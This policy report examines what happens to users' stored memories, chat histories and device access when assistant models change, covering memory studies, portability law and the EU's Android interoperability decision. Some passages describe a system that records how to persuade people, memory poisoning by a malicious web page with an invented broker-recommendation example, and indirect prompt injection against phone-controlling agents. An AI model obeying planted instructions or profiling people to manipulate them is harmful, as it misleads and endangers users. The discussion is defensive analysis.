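The way a system writes its memories can make things worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer created conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the memories that a commercial memory product had extracted from it. They measured how often the model chose the user's wrong answer when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

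For GPT-5.2 on science and medical questions, this happened 1.1% of the time with the conversation itself and 3.5% with the memory product Mem0. On moral questions, the rate was 5.7% with the conversation, 41.2% with Mem0, and 34.3% and 18.1% with two other products, MemOS and Zep. The researchers mainly blame the way the products extract memories. The products tended to save the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection, so the model later saw the misconception without the correction. When the invented user had accepted the correction in the original conversation, the rate for Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

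Memory had just as strong an effect when the user had been right. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrongly, correct memories led it to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time. Wiping the memory would remove that benefit along with the harm.

Assistants that write their own notes can also exaggerate what users tell them. Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks like the decluttering example on two assistant programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, with sixteen models. In 38.8% of runs, the assistant recorded the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact about the person. When the assistant had saved the claim, its answers in the later chat relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. When the later questions were about a different area of life, the claim still affected 43.4% of runs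 if it had been saved, compared with 17.8% if it had not.

The latest models relied on the claim in 16.8% of runs when they had not saved it and 40.8% when they had, compared with 47.3% and 75.9% for their predecessors. An upgrade might therefore reduce the problem, since a newer model is less likely to rely on saved claims. But in an ordinary upgrade, the newer model would read notes written by an older one, and the older models saved more claims. Mao and colleagues didn't test that combination, because they had each model read only its own notes.

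### Whether memory makes assistants more persuasive

The evidence on persuasion is thinner and less consistent. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people discussed an invented situation with an assistant that argued against expert recommendations. Tailoring replies to the user's context and using a warm tone each made the assistant less persuasive, but their interaction increased persuasion. Neither detectably changed how much people relied on the assistant. An upgrade that makes a model friendlier could therefore change the effect of the memories it inherits, though one experiment with strangers is weak evidence for this.

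*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones. It also cites an experiment in which access to earlier chats had no effect on how appealing people found an AI or on their social and emotional health.

A developer could also build memory specifically for persuasion. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that records, for each persona it tries to persuade, the persona's current trust and receptiveness, the strategies that have worked and the concessions made. The system stores everything it learns in this external memory, so the model's weights never change. In principle, its operator could connect a more capable model and give it a complete account of how to win the person over. A rule about memory should therefore cover what a record contains as well as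 how long a company keeps it.

### Limits a provider or law could set

The possible limits differ in how much memory passes to the new model.

| Limit | Memory the new model would still inherit |
|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Everything written since the cut-off |
| Separate memory for each project | Every project's notes, but only inside that project |
| Memory off by default | The full notes of everyone who turned it on |
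| Fresh consent when the model changes | The full notes of everyone who agrees |
| Reset when the model changes | No notes, but possibly an adapter |

An expiry date on notes is easy to explain and works even if nobody announces the upgrade. If an assistant wrote ten notes a month about someone for two years, a 90-day limit would leave a new model with about 30 of the 240. The 90 days have to count from the original conversation, though. Hermes-Agent regularly rewrites its own notes, and if each rewrite counted as a new note, an old opinion would never expire.

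Mao and colleagues found that claims spread from one subject to another. Separate projects address this, since a belief about clutter would stay in the project about clutter. They do little about a long-running project on a sensitive subject, such as someone's divorce, because the new model would receive everything it needed to continue as the user's confidant.

Turning memory off by default would protect people who never open the settings. It would not protect those who turn memory on, who are probably the heaviest users and whose saved memories likely carry the most influence from one model to the next.

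Resetting the assistant's memory at each change of model is the most direct measure. It would also make the change noticeable to users. Some of the people who protested against GPT-5 complained that it had forgotten their rapport, and users whose assistant has forgotten their name have a reason to check its answers again. The effect would wear off as they told the new model the same things.

Asking for consent is gentler, but people may click through the question. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law for US legislators, defines consent in a way that would make this harder. The request must stand alone in plain language, refusing must be as prominent and as quick as agreeing, and continuing to use the chatbot doesn't count as consent. The bill's definition was written for other uses of data, but if a provider applied it to upgrades, old memories would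 stay paused until the user answered.

A provider could also let the new model read the old notes but tell it to treat them as unverified. Mao and colleagues tried this with one model, MiniMax-M3. When the later questions were on the same subject, reliance on the user's claim fell from 36.3% to 27.8% in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 29.4% in OpenClaw. That worked better than having the user take the claim back in conversation, which lowered the rates only to 33.6% and 35.1%. The researchers didn't measure how much useful personalisation survived the instruction, which could do harm if it made an assistant doubt a recorded nut allergy.

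### Who has adopted limits

Product controls are the most common limit, and companies offer them voluntarily. ChatGPT has let users inspect and delete saved memories, and turn memory off, since OpenAI introduced the feature in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic gave each project in Claude its own memory. By default, OpenClaw saves memories in text files in the user's workspace, but it writes reusable procedures only after the user turns that function on. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a technical report on a memory system for phones, cars and homes, observes that companies increasingly promote visible and editable memory but rarely document how it works. A user may therefore see a list of memories without knowing which ones affected an answer.

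Asking an assistant to forget something does not reliably remove it from the assistant's notes. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, users spent two turns asking MiniMax-M3 to correct or delete a saved claim. Its later answers improved, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. A delete button that acts directly on the stored file would be safer, particularly before an upgrade, because the next model may respond differently to a leftover note.

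In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep identifiable personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purposes. This principle, called storage limitation, sets no fixed time limit. A provider could argue that it needs an assistant's notes for as long as the customer has an account. It could also argue that a new model serves the same purpose as the old one, so the upgrade doesn't require it to delete the notes.

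American state laws on chatbots focus on other risks. The Wiley Rein survey, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, describes no state limit on what a chatbot may remember. The closest rule is in Washington, where from January 2027 companies must prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" if they have reason to believe a user is a minor. According to the survey, this could mean disabling features that foster emotional reliance. That might restrict how an assistant uses its memories of a minor, but it would not require the company to delete them.

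The People-First Chatbot Bill would go further. The Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published it in January 2026 for legislators to adapt. Its main limits on data are:

- A company could use personal data from outside the user's own messages to shape a chatbot's answers only to fulfil an explicit request, and only with consent.
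- It could not profile a user's personality or behaviour beyond what such a request needed.
- It could not use chats to target advertisements or sell them, and would need an adult's consent to train models on them.
- It would have to delete chat logs after ten years, unless the law required it to keep them.

The first two limits could affect a handover between models. The bill counts inferences about a person as personal data, so a note recording the old model's opinion of a user might fall outside the free use of "input data" and require consent. A record of which arguments work on someone, as in *MERIT*, looks very much like profiling. But what users told the chatbot themselves could still inform every later model's answers. The ten-year limit would hardly affect that, since ten years is about eight times the 451 days that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model.

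The bill's privacy section does not require resetting memory or asking for consent when the model changes, and neither does any state law as the survey describes it. Winters and colleagues would require consent for particular uses of data, such as training. A legislature could cover upgrades by also requiring a new request for consent when the underlying model is replaced.

### What forgetting costs

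Deleting notes has almost no downside for the provider, and most of the loss falls on users. In the film-tagging experiment, starting again without personalisation led to 12 to 15 more wrong tags per hundred films. The loss, and the time needed to explain everything again, could matter much more to someone who has described a chronic illness or a complicated family over several months.

People have mixed feelings about that trade-off. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) studied attitudes towards chatbots that people confide in. Participants were less willing to use a chatbot with a memory switch than one that offered deletion, and they felt less protected by the switch. But 114 participants valued continuity, and one was glad not to have to "start from scratch each time". Another wanted only to get something off their chest and saw no need for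 anyone to store it. A single default would serve one of these two people badly, which is a reason to ask users what they prefer.

Deletion can also make errors permanent. A privacy rule might require a company to delete its transcripts but let it keep the shorter notes, which seem less intrusive. On Goyal and Ray's evidence, the new model would still inherit the old one's view of the user, and nobody could rebuild notes that were wrong or incomplete. When Qwen rebuilt notes from the full history in the experiment, 14 of 48 attempts failed, and the median cost was about $0.76 per history, or $760,000 for a million users. Converting passages for a new search model always worked and cost about $0.013 per history, or $13,000 for a million users.

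Goyal and Ray suggest keeping an encrypted copy of the original history, where policy allows, with limited access and a schedule for deletion. For a handover, the provider could move a short list of facts that the user has confirmed, such as allergies and family names, into fixed-schema records and discard the old model's opinions. It would open the encrypted history only if the user asked for a repair. This would keep much of what people miss after a reset, but the company would hold years of private conversation. Such an archive would attract thieves even if the company ran the security programme that the People-First Chatbot Bill would require. The bill would also require the government to get a wiretap warrant before demanding the archive.

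## Taking chat history and memory to another assistant

A user who objects to a new model can also switch to another assistant, and may want to take old conversations and notes along. *Data portability* is the ability to take stored data out of one service and use it in another. It lets the user, rather than the provider, choose the next model, but that model still receives the data. Its supporters mostly want to increase competition and give users more control over their data, not to help them refuse a replacement model.

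Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Protocols and Power* that large technology companies are trying to protect their position with *context*, the data about users and their projects that makes an assistant more useful over time. Someone whose assistant holds two years of context may keep using it even after the company switches to a model they dislike.

### Two ways to move the data

The user can download a file of past conversations, which contains the exact words the user and the old model wrote, and upload it to the new assistant. The user can also paste in a prepared request for the old assistant to write down the information it has about them, then paste the answer into the new one. The second method takes minutes, but the old model selects what to include and how to word it.

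Anthropic introduced an import tool of the second kind for its assistant Claude in March 2026. Some people were leaving ChatGPT at the time because OpenAI had accepted a military contract that Anthropic had turned down, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new prompt forces ChatGPT to reveal everything it knows about you*. The tool was first available only to paying customers. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* now lists it for all plans and gives these steps:

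1. The user selects "Start import" in Claude's settings and copies a prompt.
2. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant. It requests every stored memory and anything else learned from past chats, with dates and in the user's own words where possible.
3. The user pastes the answer into Claude and clicks "Add to memory".
4. Claude extracts the main points and stores them as separate entries, which the user can review.

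The prompt covers personal details, projects, preferences and standing instructions about how to respond. Its instructions to the old assistant are not to summarise and to confirm that the list is complete, but the assistant's confirmation is the user's only evidence of that.

Google announced a tool for Gemini on 26 March that supports both routes (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Its prompt for the old assistant, which 9to5Google reproduced, begins with a request to "sum up what you know about me". To transfer chat history, the user downloads an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini. Processing can take a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The old conversations then appear in Gemini's list, where the user can search, continue or delete them.

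| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the old assistant | Yes | Yes |
| Archive of past chats | No | Yes, as .zip files of up to 5 GB, five a day |
| Who can use it | Users on all plans, on the web and desktop | Adults with personal accounts |
| What may be lost | Personal details unrelated to work | Images, files and attachments |

The last entry for Gemini comes from Particle News' *Google rolls out Gemini tools to import AI memories and chat history*. Anthropic calls its memory imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in the memories. The Decoder expected the prompt to miss users' custom instructions and the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini they set up for particular tasks.

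Google at first did not offer Gemini's import tools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* reported that Google announced the British launch on 29 April 2026. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported a wider European rollout over the following weeks. Gemini's memory arrived with the import tools and was on by default, so Gemini also began to build up notes on Europeans who never imported anything, which future models could use.

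### What ChatGPT lets users take

ChatGPT has an export button for conversations but not for memory. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that the export can take up to seven days to arrive and that the download link expires after 24 hours. Business workspace users have to ask the workspace's owner about their data.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes ways to read, correct and delete memories, but no separate export or import function. Users can copy the memory summary from their settings or ask ChatGPT what it remembers. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details, so users can't rely on it to check whether ChatGPT's answer to a rival's prompt is complete. Claude users, by contrast, can view its memory in their settings exactly as the model receives it.

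The chat archive doesn't contain everything a user would miss. Tom's Guide's *Your ChatGPT history is worth saving* points out that uploading old conversations doesn't transfer memories or custom instructions, even to another ChatGPT account. The seven-day wait for the archive also leaves less time to test a replacement before a model is withdrawn. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice for GPT-4o, so someone who requested their archive on the first day might have had eight days left to try it in another assistant.

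### What European law lets people take

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have "provided" to a company, and to pass it to another company. They can also ask the first company to send it directly, where technically feasible. The right applies only if the company's legal basis for using the data is the person's consent or a contract.

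Direct transfers remain rare. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a non-profit that develops transfer tools with technology companies, doubts in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that technical difficulty is still a plausible excuse. In *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, Borem and DTI's chief technology officer, Dusseault, partly blame companies' failure to establish which recipients they can trust.

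For assistants, the main legal dispute is over what "provided" means. In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities advised that it covers what people enter and what a service observes about them, such as their search history, but not what a company infers from those data. An assistant's memory doesn't fit neatly into these categories, as the table shows for an invented user. The table's answers are a reading of the authorities' advice, not court rulings.

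| What the assistant holds | Covered by Article 20? |
|---|---|
| The user's message "I'm vegetarian" | Yes |
| A log of when she used the assistant | Yes, as observed data |
| A note saying "vegetarian" | Probably, since it repeats what she said |
| A note saying "anxious about money, needs reassurance" | Probably not, since the model inferred it |
| The assistant's answers to her | Unclear |

DTI's *AI & Data Portability* would include personal data a company uses to customise the assistant, which would probably cover both notes. Without them, the user loses much of what made the assistant useful. A company could reply that the inferences are its own work and might reveal how its system operates. Users can still request a copy of the inferences under the GDPR's separate right of access, but the company doesn't have to supply it in a form another assistant can import.

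The authorities' narrower reading would limit inherited influence, because a new assistant would receive what the user said without the old model's opinion of her. The voluntary tools do pass on that opinion, since Anthropic's prompt is a specific request for what the old assistant has learned about the user.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further than the GDPR but covers fewer companies. It regulates *gatekeepers*, large firms that the European Commission has designated for particular services. Article 6(9) requires a gatekeeper to give users, and any company they authorise, free and continuous access to the data those users provide or generate by using the service. With this access, a user could keep a rival assistant's copy of their data up to date and switch without waiting for an archive.

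The DMA lists virtual assistants among the services that the Commission can designate, but the Commission had designated none by March 2026. That month, DTI reported that the Open Markets Institute, a competition think tank, and others had called on the Commission to designate assistants and chatbots. Designating chatbots is difficult partly because the Act defines a virtual assistant as software that both answers requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. Alexa clearly meets that definition, but a chatbot that only answers questions may not. Connecting the chatbot to email or a shop would bring it closer.

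The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps customers switch between cloud services. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within another 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching. The data customers can take with them include both their inputs and the service's outputs, except trade secrets and intellectual property.

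An integrator that keeps its users' chat histories in a cloud company's software could rely on these rules when it changes supplier. The Act covers much software sold over the internet, but it is less clear whether it covers consumer chatbots. Even where it applies, the integrator's users don't get a vote on the change.

### Utah's social media law and a failed chatbot bill

Utah's Digital Choice Act requires social media companies to let users transfer their posts, contacts and other personal data to competing services. It was signed in March 2025, according to BillTrack50, and took effect on 1 July 2026. The definitions in Utah LexGraph's *Utah Digital Choice Act* concern exchanges between social media services, so a standalone assistant such as ChatGPT appears to fall outside them.

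The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made operators of companion chatbots comply with the state's consumer privacy law. That law gives people a right to a portable copy of the data they provided to a company, so the bill would probably have extended that right to users of companion apps. It passed the House 68 to 1 but did not pass the Senate, according to Ungovr, a website that tracks AI law. The bill would not have covered most general assistants, because it applied to chatbots marketed mainly for companionship.

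### Whether leaving stops a handover

Suppose a teacher has used ChatGPT for two years and dislikes its latest model, so she switches to Gemini and brings her saved memories and chat archive with her. She chose this handover to Gemini's model, so it is not automatic. The switch affects the four parts of the old influence channel differently.

| Part of the channel | What happens when she moves |
|---|---|
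| Stored memory | Gemini gets a copy, and OpenAI keeps its own until she deletes it |
| Account permissions | She has to connect her outside accounts again |
| Default placement | Her devices open the same assistant as before until she changes the setting |
| Trust and habit | She breaks the habit of opening ChatGPT but may quickly come to trust Gemini |

Having to reconnect her accounts is useful because she can decide again which ones a new model should have access to. But if she moves to Gemini, it could have more information about her than ChatGPT did, because it can draw on her Gmail, photos and search history, if she allows it, as well as the imported chats.

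The imported memory may also make her trust Gemini sooner. The reviewer in TechRadar's *'Sum up what you know about me'* found that, after the import, Gemini had the familiarity ChatGPT had built up over several years. In Tom's Guide's *I moved my ChatGPT context to Claude*, a reviewer used SkillSync to move a conversation of about 20 messages. Claude followed the tone and formatting rules she had agreed with ChatGPT, and she felt she was continuing the same conversation. Both reviewers were pleased, and neither tested whether they now checked the answers less. Still, a new assistant that already knows someone's plans and preferences gives them fewer reminders that it is new.

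*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) stresses that an assistant with memory is only reading selected notes, and that this matters more as the memory becomes more convincing. The teacher's notes are not evidence of whether Gemini gives good advice. They may even make its advice worse, since profiles drawn from chats with an OpenAI model made Gemini 2.5 Pro too agreeable in Jain and colleagues' experiment. PPC Land notes that a full archive carries over every way the user has framed a problem over months of use.

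Leaving also can't give the teacher her old model back. Google and Anthropic could offer users who protested the removal of GPT-4o only a different unfamiliar model. Her choice covers only one change of model. Google won't have to ask her when it next replaces the model behind Gemini, and the new model will receive her years of ChatGPT history along with everything she has told Gemini since.

Portability might still restrain providers. DTI argues that companies have to compete on quality if users can leave with their data. The departures over OpenAI's military contract show that some people choose an assistant for reasons other than convenience. But competition rewards whatever users like, which can include flattery, as with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Easy imports also help any newcomer that wants influence, such as a company promoting a political cause. With an import button, it could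 get a profile in an afternoon that another assistant took two years to build.

The case for portability is therefore strongest when users can leave part of the profile behind. An import could carry over confirmed facts and leave out the old model's judgements unless the user ticked them, as with memory passed on within one company. Claude already tends to drop personal details unrelated to work, which has a similar effect, though Anthropic designed this to make Claude a better collaborator at work. Neither approach helps much when users transfer a full chat archive, because a new model can draw the same conclusions from it.

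### How many people would leave

Portability protects only the people who use it, and everyone else still gets the provider's new model. The available figures for assistants are a poor guide to how many people would use it. PPC Land cites data from the web analytics company Similarweb showing that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 86.6% to 64.6% during 2025, while Gemini's rose from 5.3% to 22%.

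Those figures don't mean that a fifth of ChatGPT's users left. If total visits grew by half over the year, ChatGPT's visits would have risen by about 12% even as its share fell. Many people also use several assistants. The shift happened before either import tool existed, and PPC Land attributes much of Gemini's growth to its presence in Google's other products.

Banking is a comparable case with better data. Since 2013, a free service in Britain has moved customers' payments to their new bank within seven working days. Yet the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found in 2016 that only about 3% of personal customers switched banks in a year.

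Trying a second assistant is easier than moving a salary and a mortgage payment to another bank, so the switching rate for assistants could well be higher. At 3%, 15 million of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would leave in a year. OpenAI would notice the loss, but the other 485 million would get the next model without being asked.

### Planted instructions and stolen archives

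Text that one model writes becomes context for another, and it may contain instructions as well as facts. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as a request to use metric units. But an assistant may have stored something the user never said. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

Suppose a page planted an instruction in the old assistant's memory to recommend a certain broker whenever the user mentions savings. The old assistant could export it as if it were the user's own wish, and the new one might follow it. If the old provider later found and removed the planted memory, the copy in the new assistant would remain. Users can catch such an entry by reading the list before they paste it, and Claude lets them review the imported entries afterwards. An importing company could also treat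 every instruction as unconfirmed until the user approves it.

A stolen chat archive can reveal more than a summary would. OpenAI requires the person downloading an export from ChatGPT's settings to be signed in to the account that requested it, but this doesn't protect the file once it is on a laptop or phone. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) warns that "a portable profile is also a portable dossier", for instance when an activist's phone is searched at a checkpoint.

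The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, built a free tool called Selective Memory that reduces this exposure. It searches an exported ChatGPT or Claude archive for keywords and patterns that suggest sensitive subjects, such as health or money. The user chooses what to remove and gets a smaller file for the new assistant. The tool runs on the user's own device, but the user must first download the full archive to it.

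If one company sent the data directly to another, the user wouldn't need to keep a file. The sender would have to be sure that the recipient was genuine and would protect the data. DTI has been piloting a registry that checks recipients' security and how they ask for consent. Even an honest recipient may use the data in ways the user didn't expect. Google, for instance, uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

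### What portability costs

Companies already offer most of the tools voluntarily, and the extra computing is cheap. At GPT-6.1 Terra's prices, writing a 5,000-token summary would cost 2.5 cents, and having the new assistant read a whole archive of 2 million tokens once would cost $2. Neither step delays the release of a new model.

Official estimates of the cost of legal compliance usually cover much more than portability. In 2019, an assessment for California's attorney general put the initial cost of the state's consumer privacy law at about $2 million for a company with more than 500 employees. The law includes a right to a portable copy of personal data, but also rules on deletion, notices and the sale of data. The figure is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the initial cost of portability for a large company starting from nothing, whereas the big AI companies already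 have export systems.

A guaranteed transfer between competitors can cost far more. British banks reportedly spent about £750 million building their switching service, which handled roughly 10 million switches in its first decade, or about £75 per switch before running costs. This figure probably overstates the cost for assistants, because banks have to redirect wages and bills without missing a payment, while a late chat archive is only a nuisance. DTI expects that shared tools for moving AI data would not need radical new engineering.

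The main drawbacks for users are the time the move takes and the loss of whatever doesn't transfer. Selective Memory requires them to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one. Someone with 1,000 conversations who spent ten seconds on each would need almost three hours. Many people will take everything or nothing, because the standard tools make that easy.

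## Giving rival assistants equal access to devices and defaults

Moving chats and memories to another assistant doesn't change what a phone's buttons open. On Android, holding the home button or saying "Hey Google" still opens a Google service such as its assistant, Gemini, and Google chooses which model that service uses. An *interoperability mandate* legally requires a platform owner to give rival services the same technical access as its own. It lets people set the button or wake word to open another company's assistant, so a new Gemini model no longer gains users just because the phone opens it by default.

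An equal-access mandate does not address stored memory, account permissions or trust. The European regulators behind the main example wanted to stop one company from dominating the market for assistants, and their argument would apply even if models never changed.

### Why the button matters

*The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android* (The Next Web, April 2026) reported that Google was completing the replacement of Google Assistant with Gemini on Android, which runs on more than two billion devices. The wake word stayed the same, so someone who had said "Hey Google" for years to set alarms could keep saying it and get an answer from a large language model. A rival has to persuade the same person to install an app and remember to open it.

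Google has paid Apple heavily to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, which suggests that few people change the default. In the US antitrust case over Google Search, the court found in August 2024 that Google paid Apple about 36% of search revenue for this placement. The economist Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, puts those payments at more than $20 billion a year.

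A company that controls the button for calling up an assistant can also move its users to another company's model. Apple plans to base the next generation of its own models on Google's Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. People who use Siri would then be relying partly on Google's work without having agreed to the supplier or the model. Amazon has also put Anthropic's models into Alexa+.

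### One request on an Android phone

The European Commission adopted its Android decision on 16 July 2026 under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which requires a gatekeeper to let rivals use the same operating system features as its own services, free of charge. The Commission's explanation, *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), lists 11 features and groups them by what an assistant needs to do: start, understand the situation, act, and use the phone's computing resources.

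Suppose that in late 2027 a woman in Lyon has chosen Claude as her assistant. While making bread, she says Claude's wake word, followed by "Tell Jonas when my flight lands tomorrow, and book a taxi for then."

The phone first has to detect the woman's voice. A dedicated low-power chip listens for "Hey Google" all the time, and Scott Morton notes that Google has closed it to other companies. Google must now let Anthropic register a sound model, the pattern the chip listens for, so that Claude responds even when the screen is off. If her hands were clean, the woman could hold the home button instead. Claude would then open over whatever she was looking at and receive information about what was on the screen.

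Next, Claude has to find the flight in a confirmation email. Android's central index, AppSearch, lets an assistant search data from many apps at once. Google has tied the index to the role of default assistant, which only one app can hold. Under the decision, Claude gets the same access without being the default, provided the email app and the user have chosen to share the data. Google must also open the live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. Another feature lets assistants combine such information and offer help unprompted, for example by showing the flight number when Jonas asks about it in a chat.

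Claude sends the message through a function that the messaging app has declared, such as "send a message", and fills in the recipient and the text. Google has to make such functions available in eight of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps. If the taxi app has declared no functions, Claude can instead use *screen automation*, which opens the app in a separate virtual window and makes the booking as a person would, while she goes on kneading. Another feature covers the phone's own settings, such as "do not disturb".

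All this takes computing power. Claude can use the small models already installed on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano, and Google must ensure that they perform as well for Claude as for its own services. Anthropic can also install its own small model. Google must let Claude keep working in the background on the same terms as its own apps, so that the booking doesn't stop when the screen turns off.

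| Stage | Feature Google must open | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | No |
| Context | Central access to data from apps | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware help, including unprompted suggestions | Yes |
| Context | Live microphone, camera, screen and speaker data | No |
| Action | Functions that apps declare | Yes |
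| Action | Screen automation | Yes |
| Action | System settings | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | No |
| Resources | The rival's own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Running in the background | No |

Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12 features, out of 13 in the draft of April 2026. The two counts probably differ only in grouping, since the Commission's list puts access to Google's own apps under the functions that apps declare, while the draft listed it separately. The draft, according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), would also have let any app contribute to Android's proactive suggestions. The Commission did drop that item, but rivals can still build suggestions of their own.

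Google must deliver the features with Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) gives July 2027 as when users will start to benefit, presumably because Android 18 should be out by then. The only part that can wait until 1 August 2028 is letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Until then, the woman in Lyon may have to choose between Claude's wake word and Google's.

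Google may not make a rival's features depend on confusing settings or extra steps. When Google adds a function to any of the 11 features for itself, it must give rivals that function at the same time. The duty also covers Android phones from other manufacturers, but those manufacturers can still choose the default assistant on a new phone and sell that position.

### Certification for five features

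For the five features marked "yes" in the table, Google may give access only to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment must finish within four weeks.

According to Wolters Kluwer, a "Qualified AI assistant" must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software that acts by itself. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and monitor how well the assistant withstands them. Google or an outside body it has approved certifies the assistant. Google can revoke a certificate, and it can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

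This scheme would be a re-evaluation gate if an assistant had to apply again whenever its developer replaced the model. Neither the Commission's explanation nor Wolters Kluwer's account of the measures mentions such a rule. In both, the certificate belongs to the assistant, so Claude could presumably qualify with one model and keep its access to the woman's email and taxi app when Anthropic switched to another.

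Google writes the terms, so it could add a renewal rule, and the conditions would justify one. An assistant's resistance to attack depends heavily on its model, so a test of the old model is poor evidence about the new one. A four-week wait would be tolerable for a flagship that appears once or twice a year. But a company that replaced its model as often as DeepSeek, about every two months, would have an application pending nearly half the time. While it waited, the company could use the certified snapshot for the five features and let the new model answer ordinary questions.

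However, a renewal rule of this kind might apply only to Google's competitors. The certification scheme governs third-party access, and the Commission's explanation includes no requirement that Google certify Gemini. Each new Claude or ChatGPT model would have to wait for approval, while Google could put each new Gemini model behind the home button immediately. The conditions must be non-discriminatory, so rivals would have grounds to demand that Gemini pass the same tests. Having outside certifiers examine every company's new models, including Google's, would be fairer and would also put a check on the largest handovers.

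### Google's security objections

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already get safe access to Android because phone makers vet them, and that the decision removes this protection. Two of Google's Android security managers made the detailed case in August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). They point out that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. Those apps run in sandboxes, which keep them away from other apps' data. The decision would let assistants reach outside their sandboxes.

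One danger is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant reads, such as the web page that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory. An assistant confined to a chat window can do little with an instruction to forward the user's passwords, but one that can operate every app on the phone could carry it out. Gemini faces this danger too, so it is a reason to test anyone who gets the access rather than to give it to Google alone.

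Kleidermacher and Liderman also identify what they regard as three loopholes:

- Live data from the microphone, camera and screen is outside the certification scheme, so Google must offer it to any app.
- Users can bypass certification and grant even screen automation to an app that nobody has vetted.
- Outside certifiers can approve an assistant without Google or the phone's maker reviewing the decision.

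The second is the most worrying. A scammer who can talk somebody into a bank transfer can probably talk them through a settings menu. Delaying the bypass by a day might help, because many scams depend on rushing the victim, but Google would have to show that the delay was necessary and proportionate.

The third objection needs a qualification because Google wouldn't review every approval, but it would have considerable power over the certifiers who did. Wolters Kluwer reports that Google approves them, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals.

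The post's fraud figures are alarming, including $442 billion lost to scams worldwide in a year. But they don't settle the question, because they cover phone and online fraud in general, not fraud committed through an assistant with deep access to a phone. Twelve security specialists signed the post, several from firms that sell testing or certification. They may well be right about the risks, but some of their employers might gain from more certification. Apple (2026) raised similar concerns about the April draft, including accidental recording by assistants that listen for a wake word, but it has an interest in how Europe applies the same article to iPhones.

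The Commission's main answer to privacy and security objections is that users decide which assistants may use which features. Europe's privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply, and Google may take measures strictly necessary to protect the system. Crofts (2026), in *Google, Apple need to preserve AI assistant choice, senior EU official says*, reported that a director in the Commission's digital directorate had rejected the objections, saying safeguards were in place. Scott Morton, discussing Apple, adds that people who want an assistant to read their email and check their bank balance are asking for exactly this access.

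That last argument applies only to an assistant the user chose knowing what it was like, not to a fake one or a trusted one whose developer later replaces the model. The woman in Lyon agreed to let Claude operate her taxi app after seeing what Claude was like in 2027. The Commission's explanation doesn't provide for asking her again when a different model operates the app in 2028.

### Does Google still decide who gets in?

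Wolters Kluwer makes the opposite objection. The five features that require certification cover most of what makes an assistant useful, because they let it see what the user is doing and act on it. Until a rival is certified, it can respond to its own wake word but can't match Gemini on the tasks people would use it for.

The conditions are also hard to check from outside. A regulator can test whether software responds to a request, but there is no agreed measure of whether an assistant is "adequately hardened". Google could reject a competitor for reasons that sound defensible, and the Commission would have to investigate each case.

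The certification scheme is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2025 decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, which held that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over which third parties benefit. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission most likely changed its position because it considers AI agents riskier than headphones or watches. That would be a sensible reason, since agents have only recently become able to run other apps, but the Commission could have left the decision on each applicant entirely to outsiders.

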